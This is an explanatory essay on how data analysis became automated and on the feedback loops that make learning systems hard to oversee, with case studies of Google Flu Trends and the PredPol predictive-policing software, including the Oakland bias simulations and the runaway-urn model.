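# From Big Data Analytics to AI That Learns and Acts: Feedback Loops, Speed and Human Control

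## From data analysis done by people to systems that learn and act

Big data analytics means searching very large data sets for patterns that people then interpret and act on. An online retailer, for example, might search several years of orders for signs that customers are about to stop buying, and its managers might then decide to send those customers a discount. The practice grew with the web, because websites, payment systems and sensors record far more than any group of people could read. At first computers did the searching and people did most of the other work, including picking the question, preparing the data, judging whether a pattern meant anything and choosing what to do about it.

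Since the early 2010s, engineers have increasingly automated that remaining work. Many organisations now run learning systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data and which operators may refit after release. Some of these systems choose the patterns, act on them without human approval, and then learn from data that their own actions have shaped. Correcting a system that has already acted on a doubtful pattern and learned from the result is harder than leaving that pattern out of an analyst's report. How much harder depends on which steps people still carry out and how fast the automated steps run.

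### The steps of an analysis

Engineers call the chain of steps from raw data to action a pipeline. The retailer collects its order records. An analyst cleans them by merging duplicate customers and repairing missing dates. The analyst then chooses variables, which are the quantities the model will use, such as the number of days since a customer's last order. Fitting a model means finding the formula that best links those variables to the outcome, in this case whether the customer left. Someone interprets the formula, decides who should get a discount, and sends it. The discounts change what customers buy, so their effects appear in the next records the retailer collects.

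Automation advanced unevenly along this chain rather than step by step. De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues explained in *Automating Data Science* (2021) that it went furthest where someone could state the goal precisely. Once an analyst has chosen a data set and a score to maximise, a program can try many models and settings and keep the best. Researchers call this automated machine learning, or AutoML. In a contest in 2015 and 2016, one such program, Auto-sklearn, clearly beat human experts, although experts could still improve the best programs' results by hand.

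Cleaning and preparing data, which takes an estimated 80 percent of the human effort in a typical project, proved harder to automate. De Bie and colleagues describe a study of shrubs in the warming tundra whose researchers had to match plant measurements to temperature records by place and date, correct misspelt plant names and remove implausible readings. A program can do much of this on request, but recognizing that temperature belongs in the analysis takes knowledge of the subject. Exploration, or finding out which questions a data set can answer, was even harder to automate because it also depends on that knowledge.

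*Human-AI Collaboration in Data Science* (2019) reported that start-ups such as H2O and DataRobot were building tools that also deployed finished models and monitored them. Each date below is one when a tool was in use somewhere, but many organisations adopted it later or never.

| Step | Work involved | Progress of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Recording events and measurements | Routine early on, through websites and sensors |
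| Clean | Repairing errors, merging sources | Partial by 2021; people still chose what to merge |
| Choose variables | Turning raw records into usable quantities | Working prototype in 2015 |
| Fit a model | Selecting and tuning a method | Ahead of human experts in a 2015–16 contest; cloud services from 2017 |
| Interpret | Explaining the result | Short written reports for a few kinds of data by 2021 |
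| Decide | Turning a prediction into a choice | Simple wherever an organisation lets a cut-off score settle the matter |
| Act | Putting the model to work | Commercial tools in development by 2019 |
| Collect again | Feeding results back into the model | Continuous in some recommendation systems by 2022 |

### The Data Science Machine

In 2015 Max Kanter, a master's student at MIT, and his adviser Kalyan Veeramachaneni presented the Data Science Machine, a system that automatically chose which variables to analyze, a task that had long seemed to require human intuition. MIT News' *Automating big-data analysis* illustrates the task with the example of predicting which students will drop out of online courses. Two useful signs were how long before a deadline a student started a problem set and how much time the student spent on the course website compared with classmates. MIT's course platform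 recorded neither figure, so someone had to think of them and compute them from the data it did record.

The Data Science Machine replaced that thinking by automatically generating many candidate variables. Databases keep different kinds of information in separate tables linked by identification numbers, and the system followed those links. Given one table of products with their costs and another of customers' orders, it copied the costs into the orders and then computed the total, average and minimum cost per order. It applied further operations to the results, taking averages of sums or minima of averages, and split them by categories such as day of the week. It then narrowed down the candidates by looking for correlations among them, and tested combinations of the rest on sample data to see which predicted best.

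Kanter and Veeramachaneni entered the system in three data science competitions with a total of 906 teams, and it finished ahead of 615 of them. Its predictions were 94, 96 and 87 percent as accurate as those of the winning entries. The system took between two and twelve hours to produce each entry, while human teams typically worked for months.

Competition organisers also do much of the work in advance by deciding what to predict and how to score it. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020), a review that Veeramachaneni co-wrote, listed what people outside competitions still did mostly by hand: turning a business problem into a prediction task, building the labelled examples, and interpreting the result for the organisation. Kanter himself called the machine "a natural complement to human intelligence".

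### Language models as analysts

Developers have since applied language models to those manual steps. A data agent is an AI system that uses a language model to query, analyse and report on data by itself. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that tune databases, clean and combine tables, write queries, draw charts and compose reports, and grades them on a six-step scale of autonomy borrowed from self-driving cars. In the more established systems, a person still designs the pipeline and the agent carries out particular procedures within it. Newer research prototypes take a request in ordinary language and assemble the pipeline themselves, while people review the plan and the outcome. Luo and colleagues describe people as shifting from designers to supervisors, though the prototypes mostly work in restricted settings with hand-picked tools and data.

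Someone who supervises an analysis sees less of it than someone who designs it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, reports that a more autonomous agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to combine and retrieves more data than it returns, without a person inspecting each action. An early mistake can also pass unnoticed into every later step, which Luo and colleagues count among the main differences between data agents and general-purpose assistants.

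### Training, retraining and frozen models

Training is the fitting step in the pipeline. In the notation of De Bie and colleagues, it means finding

$$\arg\min_{f \in F} L(f, E)$$

where $E$ is a set of examples with known outcomes, $F$ is the family of formulas under consideration, and $L$ measures how badly a formula $f$ does on the examples. The computer searches $F$ for the formula with the smallest error. Retraining repeats the search with a newer $E$.

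Some developers train and test a model, then release it without updating it afterwards. Unless it includes deliberate randomness, such a frozen model gives the same output for the same input until someone replaces it, which makes it comparatively easy to inspect. But customers change their habits, and a model fitted to last year's orders gradually stops working, a problem engineers call concept drift. Other developers let the model keep learning in use. It adapts better to such changes, but within a month it may no longer be the version that a tester approved.

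Software can do part of the work of maintaining a model. De Bie and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to automate regular checks of a model's error rate and send an alert when it worsens. Retraining on new data also looked easy to automate, provided that the conditions behind the original design still held. Checking whether those conditions still hold is harder to automate.

A frozen model may still react to its surroundings. A thermostat, for example, turns the furnace on and off all day by the same rule. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) calls this control feedback. A smart thermostat also changes its rule when it adjusts how early it starts the furnace based on how steady the temperature was. Continuous learning adds this second kind of feedback, which the paper calls behavioural feedback.

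### A video feed that learns from its own choices

Gilbert and colleagues use an imaginary video app as an example. A video starts when the user opens the app, and the user can watch it to the end or swipe to the next one. A programmer could write a rule for choosing videos, such as showing recent ones on whatever topic the user most often finishes. With a learning system, the programmer only has to choose a quantity to increase, such as clicks or minutes watched. The system shows videos, observes how the user responds and adjusts what it shows next.

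Suppose a new user finishes two cooking videos on the first evening. The feed shows more cooking the next day, and the user clicks on some of it. The record now contains many clicks on cooking and none on astronomy, because the feed offered no astronomy. A model that retrains on this record will rate cooking higher again. The user might well prefer astronomy, but the model cannot learn this from the record. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it later receives or trains on. Designers can weaken the loop by having the feed occasionally show unfamiliar topics. They have less influence over video makers, who may notice what the feed promotes and turn to outrage or conspiracy theories to get their videos promoted.

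Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated how far such a loop can drift in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. Their simulated platform had 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one more interested in a certain video than the other. Users who were not recommended the video left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. The researchers built the departures and the arrival pattern into the model, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure a real platform. In another of their simulations, the loop was helpful because new observations gradually corrected the system's initial underestimate of one group's interest.

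*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shows how quickly such a loop can run. It describes the company's recommendation software, which runs in BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance product for other businesses. In the older method, batch training, a system stores user actions and trains on them later in bulk. Monolith can also train online. One stream of data carries users' clicks and likes, another carries information about what the system showed them, and a program joins the two into training examples within moments of a click. The training computers learn from these examples as they arrive and send updated numbers to the computers that serve users.

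The whole model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy often, so Liu and colleagues copy it in two parts. Every minute or so, they copy the numbers that represent individual users and items, but only for users and items that new data has affected. They copy the rest of the network, which changes slowly, once a day, when traffic is lowest. In their worked example, 100,000 users and items change in a minute, which comes to about 400 megabytes. No reviewer could read through that many changes before the next set arrived.

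Liu and colleagues tested whether updating a model more often improves its predictions. On a public set of advertising clicks, they compared update intervals of five hours, one hour and thirty minutes, scoring each by AUC, the chance that the model ranks an advertisement the user clicked above one the user ignored. AUC rose slightly as the interval shortened, from 79.66 to 79.78 to 79.80 percent, against about 79.4 for batch training. A seven-day live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models showed a much larger benefit, with AUC between 14 and 18 percent better than under batch training. Both tests measured how well the model predicted clicks, so they don't show whether users were better off.

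### Loops through the data and loops through the outcome

A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications can create every kind of feedback loop that Pagan and colleagues distinguish. Its decisions can discourage some people from applying. They can also change an applicant's actual ability to repay, or only the credit score used to measure it. The two remaining kinds matter most when correcting the model, because they call for different remedies.

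One feedback loop runs through the training data. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. When it retrains its model, the data include no repayment records for applicants the earlier model turned down, so the new model can't learn from mistaken refusals. Hiring software has the same problem, because an employer sees the work of only the candidates it hired. The remedy is to collect the missing evidence, for example by lending to a few applicants the model would refuse, at some cost to the bank.

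In the other loop, the prediction affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose the bank grants a risky applicant the loan but charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the record is complete and correct, and it confirms a prediction that helped cause the default. More such records would only strengthen the error. The bank would need to know how similar borrowers fare at a lower rate. Pagan and colleagues add that the loop closes only if the bank uses the outcome again, for instance to retrain the model.

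Predictions can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One estimates which patients will soon return to hospital. Patients with high scores get extra care, and if that care keeps them at home, the prediction looks wrong. The other estimates the chance of death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the prediction looks right. Judged by accuracy alone, the helpful model would look worse than it is and the dangerous one better. Researchers call this performative prediction and have developed mathematics to describe what happens when such a model is repeatedly retrained.

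### People in the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated system owe much to the debate over weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted weapons by whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. Human Rights Watch gave the armed drones of the time as an example, since they needed a human command to select a target and fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene.

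Both terms also apply to civilian systems. A loan officer who must sign each refusal is in the loop. An officer who monitors software that sends out refusals, and can suspend it, is on the loop. A bank has a reason to prefer having the officer on the loop, because a system that needs a signature for each refusal can work no faster than the officer. But an officer on the loop protects applicants only by noticing a fault and stopping the software in time.

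Three control problems recur wherever organisations automate these steps, whether in forecasting, policing, finance, welfare or war. The system may shape the data that people would use to check it, as the bank's refusals do. It may make decisions faster than anyone can review them, as a feed does when it updates every minute. And people may keep formal authority but in practice leave the decisions to the system.

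The last of these is the hardest to see from outside, because the organisation chart still shows a person in charge. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists as a myth the belief that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. It also lists the belief that systems reliably hand control back to people in unusual situations. Most systems cannot judge their own limits well enough to do so.

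Human oversight is therefore meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. EDPS (2026) advised in a checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries it out, and that riskier uses need more formal and robust arrangements. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, observed that a policy document may place a person in the loop while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information. EDPS also asks for things an outsider could verify, such as training records, logs, a route of appeal, and operators with the authority to override or suspend the system.

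## Google Flu Trends: a forecast undone by changes in its own data

Google Flu Trends was a public website that used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. The model only produced estimates for health officials, journalists and the public to read, and people still made every decision. The problem was in the input data, because the relationship between searches and flu changed after Google fitted the model.

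Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008) presented Flu Trends as a way to use search data for the public good. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks a network of clinics what share of their patients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It publishes the results one to two weeks later. Google could count searches within about a day, so Flu Trends tried to estimate the CDC's figure before the CDC published it.

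### How Google chose 45 searches

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, the engineers who built the model, describe their method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States. For each search, they computed its weekly share of all searches in each state, so that growth in Google's overall traffic would not look like an epidemic. They compared these shares with CDC figures for nine regions over 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007, for a total of 1,152 data points.

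They linked searches to illness with a simple formula:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches about flu, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The function $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln(x/(1-x))$ maps shares between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted coefficients.

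To decide which searches belonged in $Q$, a program tried each of the 50 million alone in each region. It fitted the formula to 96 of the 128 weeks, estimated the other 32, and repeated this until every week had been left out once. This took 450 million models. The program ranked the searches by how closely their estimates followed the CDC's figures, then combined them one at a time, starting with the best. The combined searches matched the CDC's figures most closely when there were 45 of them, and much less closely once the 81st, "oscar nominations", was added.

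The procedure used no knowledge of influenza, yet all 45 searches it chose appeared to concern flu or related illnesses. The finished model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks that were not used to choose the searches.

### Flu or winter

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that will not recur. The more candidates a program tries, the more of them will match the data by luck, and Google had tens of thousands of candidate search terms for every data point. The 1,152 points also held less information than 1,152 independent points would, because they covered only four winters.

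American high schools play basketball in winter, so searches for "high school basketball" rise and fall roughly with flu. David Lazer, a political scientist who led an outside evaluation of Flu Trends, told Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* that Google had picked out and removed such spurious matches but never made clear on what grounds. Ginsberg and colleagues instead report that basketball ranked among the top 100 searches but fell below the automatic cut-off at 45, so nobody had to remove it by hand. Either way, a close match with the CDC's figures did not show whether a search was related to flu or only to winter.

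Leaving out some weeks for testing does little to solve this problem. Basketball searches would track flu about as well in the omitted weeks, because those were winter weeks too. The 42 later weeks covered one more ordinary flu season. The model needed to be tested on a flu outbreak at an unusual time of year.

### Two failures in opposite directions

That test came in spring 2009, when a new strain of influenza, often called swine flu, reached the United States. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and the CDC, found a correlation of only 0.29 between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures from March to August. Nearly half the search volume in the model concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. Olson, Konty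 and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the model had registered about 3 percent of the extra illness that doctors reported nationally that spring.

Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new one used about 160 searches, mostly for symptoms, and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. Its national estimates followed the autumn wave closely. But in the winter of 2012–13 it overestimated flu, whereas the old model had underestimated it. For the week starting 13 January 2013, it estimated that 10.56 percent of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52 percent.

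Correlation, the measure Google had used to choose its searches, gave little sign of this second failure. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates still accounted for 90 percent of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's national figures that season. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, not whether their levels match, so estimates that were exactly double the true figures every week would still be perfectly correlated with them.

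The problem extended beyond that winter. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The same team compared Google's estimates with two alternatives, measuring each by the average size of its error in percentage points of doctor visits.

| Estimate | What went into it | Mean absolute error |
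|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Current searches | 0.486 |
| Lagged CDC data | CDC reports at least two weeks old, plus the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined | The above, plus Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

Doctors' reports from earlier weeks gave a better picture of current flu levels than current searches did. Each week's error in Google's estimates also helped predict the next week's, and the size of the errors varied with the season, so anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's reports could have corrected much of the overestimate.

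### Why the searches changed

Lazer's team thought Google's own search engine was the likely cause. They used the term "algorithm dynamics" for changes that engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as fever or cough now returned possible diagnoses. Someone who searched for general information about flu might click on a suggested search for treatments. Google would then record another flu search although nobody else had fallen ill, and a model that assumed a fixed relationship between the share of such searches and the level of illness would raise its estimate.

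This account is plausible but unproved, because the evidence for it is timing and correlation. The overestimates had begun by August 2011, soon after the first change, and searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell a cold from flu moved closely with Flu Trends' errors. But Google had never published the list of searches in the model, so the researchers could not check whether it included the affected ones. They also could not switch off the suggestions to see what happened. The February 2012 change came too late to explain the error in the first week of that year, when Google's estimate was already about 65 percent too high.

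In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues blamed the error on heavy news coverage in 2012–13, which they argued had led worried but healthy people to search for flu. They had seen a similar effect at the launch, when the *New York Times* printed one of the search terms the model used and searches for it rose immediately. Their software could filter out sudden spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but not a surge that lasted all season.

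Lazer and colleagues called the evidence for this explanation tenuous because the errors had begun well before that winter's coverage and the 2009 model had handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from the years of those scares, and Cook and colleagues left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their accuracy figures because of "tremendous media attention". News coverage may well have made the 2012–13 errors worse, but it does not explain those of the year before, for which the search suggestions remain the better explanation.

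If Lazer's team is right, the search engine contained a feedback loop. It usually bases its suggestions on what other people have searched for, which makes popular searches more popular. This loop would have altered the data that Flu Trends used, but Flu Trends did not cause it.

### "Correlation is enough"

Five months before the launch, the editor of *Wired* magazine had argued in *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) that this way of working would replace the scientific method. He wrote that scientists with enough data could stop looking for models and let algorithms find the patterns, because "Correlation is enough". Google, for instance, ranked web pages by the links leading to them without knowing why one page was better than another.

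*The End of Theory?*, a reply published within days on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), asks how to act on a finding that people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle, or people in poor health may avoid it because it harms them. In the second case, advising everyone to eat more spinach would do harm. Acting on a correlation requires knowing what produces it, and that takes models and experiments.

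CITP acknowledged that enough data can rule out a match that arose by chance, but the flu case shows that this depends on which data are plentiful. Having more search terms gave Google more opportunities for false matches. Only data from more flu seasons, which come once a year, could have exposed those matches.

The result counts against Anderson's argument, but it does not quite show that forecasting needs theory. The lagged CDC model that beat Google contained no account of how influenza spreads. It relied on flu levels usually being similar to those of a few weeks earlier. Its advantage was that its data came from patients whom doctors had examined, while Google had to infer illness from search behaviour, which could change for other reasons.

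Lazer's team called the wider mistake "big data hubris", the often unstated assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection rather than add to it. The criticism applies more to big data enthusiasts than to Google's engineers. Ginsberg and colleagues had written in 2009 that their system was no replacement for official surveillance, and had warned that panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates. In practice, though, the original model used CDC figures only in training and not during the flu season, as Stefansen (2014) confirmed in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*.

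### What the searches could add

The table above also contains the best argument for Flu Trends. Adding Google's estimates to the old CDC reports reduced the error from 0.311 to 0.232, or by about a quarter, so the searches did hold information that the reports lacked. For the 2013–14 season Lazer and colleagues combined the two sources like this:

$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + \sum_{i=1}^{52} \gamma_i W_{it}$$

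$F_t$ is the CDC's figure for week $t$ and $G_t$ is Google's estimate. The brackets contain Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier, so the formula corrects for recent errors. The last term adjusts for the week of the year. The combined model's average error was 0.085, compared with 0.211 for Google alone. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions.

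Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, defended the system more fully. They pointed out that the CDC bases its first figure for any week on incomplete reports and revises it for weeks afterwards. Earlier evaluations, including that of Lazer's team, had used the final figures, which officials did not have at the time. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Google estimate using the previous three weeks of Google and CDC data. This cut the mean squared error by 44 percent in ordinary seasons and by at least 80 percent in 2012–13. Adding the corrected estimates to forecasts one to four weeks ahead cut the forecasts' error by about a fifth.

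Members of Lazer's team later tried putting human judgement back into the choice of searches. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, surveyed 654 people, whose browsing they could see, about their symptoms. Trained coders then separated searches that suggested illness from those that followed the news, such as "Obama sore throat". A model using the selected searches had a modestly lower average error (0.157) than one that used only past flu figures (0.175).

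### Two weeks to notice, two years to correct

An inflated estimate could mislead an official deciding how much vaccine to stock, but it did not automatically trigger an order. The official could also compare it with a count that did not depend on Google. Copeland and colleagues explain that Google could offer the service only where such counts existed, because it needed them to fit the model. New York City had a local count that was just as fast, because its health department collected data on emergency-room visits with a delay of about a day. Olson and colleagues found this local count more accurate than Flu Trends.

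The CDC's figures could therefore reveal an error within about two weeks, but Google took much longer to act. Cook and colleagues had said in 2011 that annual updates would continue, but Copeland and colleagues later acknowledged that Google had not updated the model every year because the 2009 version seemed to be doing well. Google corrected the model in autumn 2013, two years after the long run of overestimates began. The correction dampened the effect of news coverage, but the next season's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30 percent above the CDC's.

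Outsiders could see the errors but had little chance of finding their causes. Google kept its list of search terms secret because publishing a term changed how many people searched for it, as had happened at the launch. When Lazer and colleagues found that a file of past estimates was mislabeled, they could not reach anyone at Google to ask about it.

In October 2014 Google introduced a model that took in CDC data throughout the season, much as its critics had recommended. Kandula and Shaman found that it was not markedly better than earlier versions. The model ran for one season. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), Google announced, without giving a reason, that it would stop maintaining its own site and instead supply search data to researchers at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, and to the CDC's influenza division.

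## Predictive policing: a model trained on what its own patrols discover

Predictive policing uses software to forecast where crimes will happen, or who will commit them, so that police can act beforehand. A police force's crime records depend partly on where its officers have been, and the forecasts influence where they go next. The force has no independent count of crime comparable to the doctors' reports that exposed the errors of Google Flu Trends.

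The best-studied forecasting product is PredPol, from an American company founded in 2012 that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Almost sixty US cities were using it by 2015.

### Burglaries as aftershocks

An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and seismologists have a standard formula for how that extra risk fades. Burglaries cluster in a similar way, with one break-in often followed by others close by. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how they adapted the formula for the Los Angeles police. Their software divided the map into boxes 150 metres on a side and estimated a crime rate for each:

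$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta \omega e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the expected rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$, and $\mu_n$ is the box's background rate, estimated from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time $t_n^i$, temporarily raises the rate. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and $\omega$ sets how quickly that increase fades. The model's only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

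The software collected new crime reports from the police database every hour. At four each morning, it refitted the formula and ranked the boxes. Commanders then printed a map of the top twenty for officers to take on patrol. Officers visited these boxes when they had time between calls and decided for themselves what to do there.

A commander could easily review twenty boxes a shift, so speed was not the obstacle to oversight. But the map did not show whether a box ranked high because it had more crime or because earlier patrols had recorded more of it. The formula has no term for police presence. Mohler and colleagues note that police may cut short a run of aftershock crimes, and that the model does not account for this.

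Crimes enter police records in two main ways, which researchers call reported crime and discovered crime. When a resident comes home to a broken window and reports a burglary, that reported crime is recorded whether or not a patrol was nearby. When an officer searches someone and finds drugs, that discovered crime would not have been recorded if the officer had been elsewhere. Reported crime is not a neutral measure, because many victims never call the police and willingness to call varies between neighbourhoods, but only discovered crime depends directly on where the software sends patrols.

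### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, asked what PredPol's formula would do with biased records. They needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and chose drug use because people report it in a national health survey. To estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, they combined the survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

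Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, with more users where more people lived. But in the 2010 police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places already over-represented in the records. Police following it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. At this stage the software reproduced an existing bias without adding to it.

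A simulation tested whether the bias would grow. In it, patrols discovered 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes were added to the data for later days. The algorithm predicted with steadily increasing confidence that most crime lay in the boxes it was already targeting. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation doesn't show whether patrols actually find extra crime.

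PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applies to any records that vary with police attention or with residents' willingness to report. Lum added that the feedback result does not depend on accurate estimates of drug use, because the loop would distort even a data set that started out representative.

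That second point holds only if patrols add crime records. They plausibly do for drug possession, but are much less likely to for burglary, which the victim can report whether or not police are patrolling the area. PredPol's choice of crimes therefore removed much of the danger, though not the problem of unequal reporting.

### An urn that fills with its own draws

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the loop with a model simple enough to allow proofs. An urn holds one ball for each crime recorded in two areas, A and B, coloured by area. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the matching area and put the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, but crimes in the area without a patrol add no balls.

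Suppose a patrol has a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime in either area. If A has 60 percent of the balls, it gets 60 percent of the patrols and, on average, 60 percent of the new balls, so its share doesn't tend to return to the correct 50 percent. Early discoveries shift the share a lot because the urn holds few balls. Each later ball shifts it less, so the share settles at a level set largely by early luck. If each area starts with one ball, every long-run split is equally likely. Two cities with identical crime could end up with opposite patrol maps, and each city's records would appear to justify its map.

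Now let the chance be 11 percent in A and 10 percent in B. The correct share of patrols for A, in proportion to crime, is 11/21, or 52.4 percent. If A currently has a share $p$ of the balls, its expected share of new ones is

$$\frac{0.11p}{0.11p + 0.10(1-p)}$$

which is greater than $p$ for every value between 0 and 1. With half the balls, A supplies 52.4 percent of the new ones, which is the right answer. But once its share of the urn reaches 52.4 percent, it supplies 54.8 percent of the new ones. The share keeps rising, and in the long run every patrol goes to A. The urn counts the difference in crime twice, once in deciding where to patrol and again in what the patrol finds.

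Ensign and colleagues also tried the urn with figures from two areas of Oakland, which had 609 and 379 past drug arrests. Patrolling in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area. The urn started by sending about 62 percent there, and in simulation that share rose to 100 percent.

The proof establishes the final share but not how long it takes to reach it. An urn that keeps every ball drifts very slowly when the two rates are close. At 11 and 10 percent, the smaller pile would have to grow ten-billion-fold for an even split to become ten balls to one. PredPol's one-year window would make any drift faster, because old records would no longer slow it. If a police force refilled the urn once a year using only the previous year's discoveries, the odds in favour of A would rise by a tenth each year, on average, and take about 23 years to go from even to nine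 to one. A commander in post for a few of those years would probably see a stable ranking.

The repair is to discard some of the discoveries from the area with more patrols. When a patrol in A discovers a crime, the police add a ball only with a probability equal to B's share of the urn, and the other way round. If A has 80 percent of the balls, the urn keeps one in five of A's discoveries and four in five of B's. With $c_A$ and $c_B$ as the chances of discovering a crime, the expected new balls arrive in the ratio

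$$p\,c_A(1-p) : (1-p)\,c_B\,p = c_A : c_B$$

The patrol shares cancel, so A's share of the urn moves towards the correct value. A police force could do this without access to the forecasting software's code, because the correction changes only the input data. It would, though, need a reliable record of where its officers had been.

Adding reported crimes also helps, because residents report crime in both areas whether or not a patrol is there. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports weaken the runaway effect but cannot remove it without the repair. The table applies the urn model to the areas with 11 and 10 percent chances of discovery, and assumes that residents' reports reflect the true difference in crime.

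| What adds balls to the urn | Long-run share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| Discoveries only | 100% |
| Discoveries, plus reports on 1.1% of days in A and 1% in B | 63.4% |
| Discoveries, plus reports on 11% of days in A and 10% in B | 53.6% |
| Discoveries only, with the repair | 52.4% (correct) |

When reports are plentiful, the remaining error is small, so the danger depends heavily on which crimes a department feeds into its software. But if residents of B report a smaller share of the crimes they suffer, the reports add a separate error that the repair does not correct.

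### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose twenty boxes on a map for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, so the inputs were mostly reported crimes.

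The algorithm forecast crime better than the analysts. In the Southwest division, on days when officers were not using the map being measured, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent. The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4 percent reduction at average patrol levels, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, and no statistically significant reduction with the analysts' maps.

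The 7.4 percent figure comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, but the random draw did not assign that time. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they may well have been freer on days with less crime. The draw allows a more direct comparison of the two maps. In the Foothill division, which used each map for 62 days, police recorded 346 target crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the trials were not precise enough to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

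That later paper looked at arrests in the same trials. The shares of arrestees who were Black, Latino and white did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they used the analysts' maps. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the algorithm's maps, but arrests across the divisions as a whole did not rise. The paper attributes the doubling to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes, because arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

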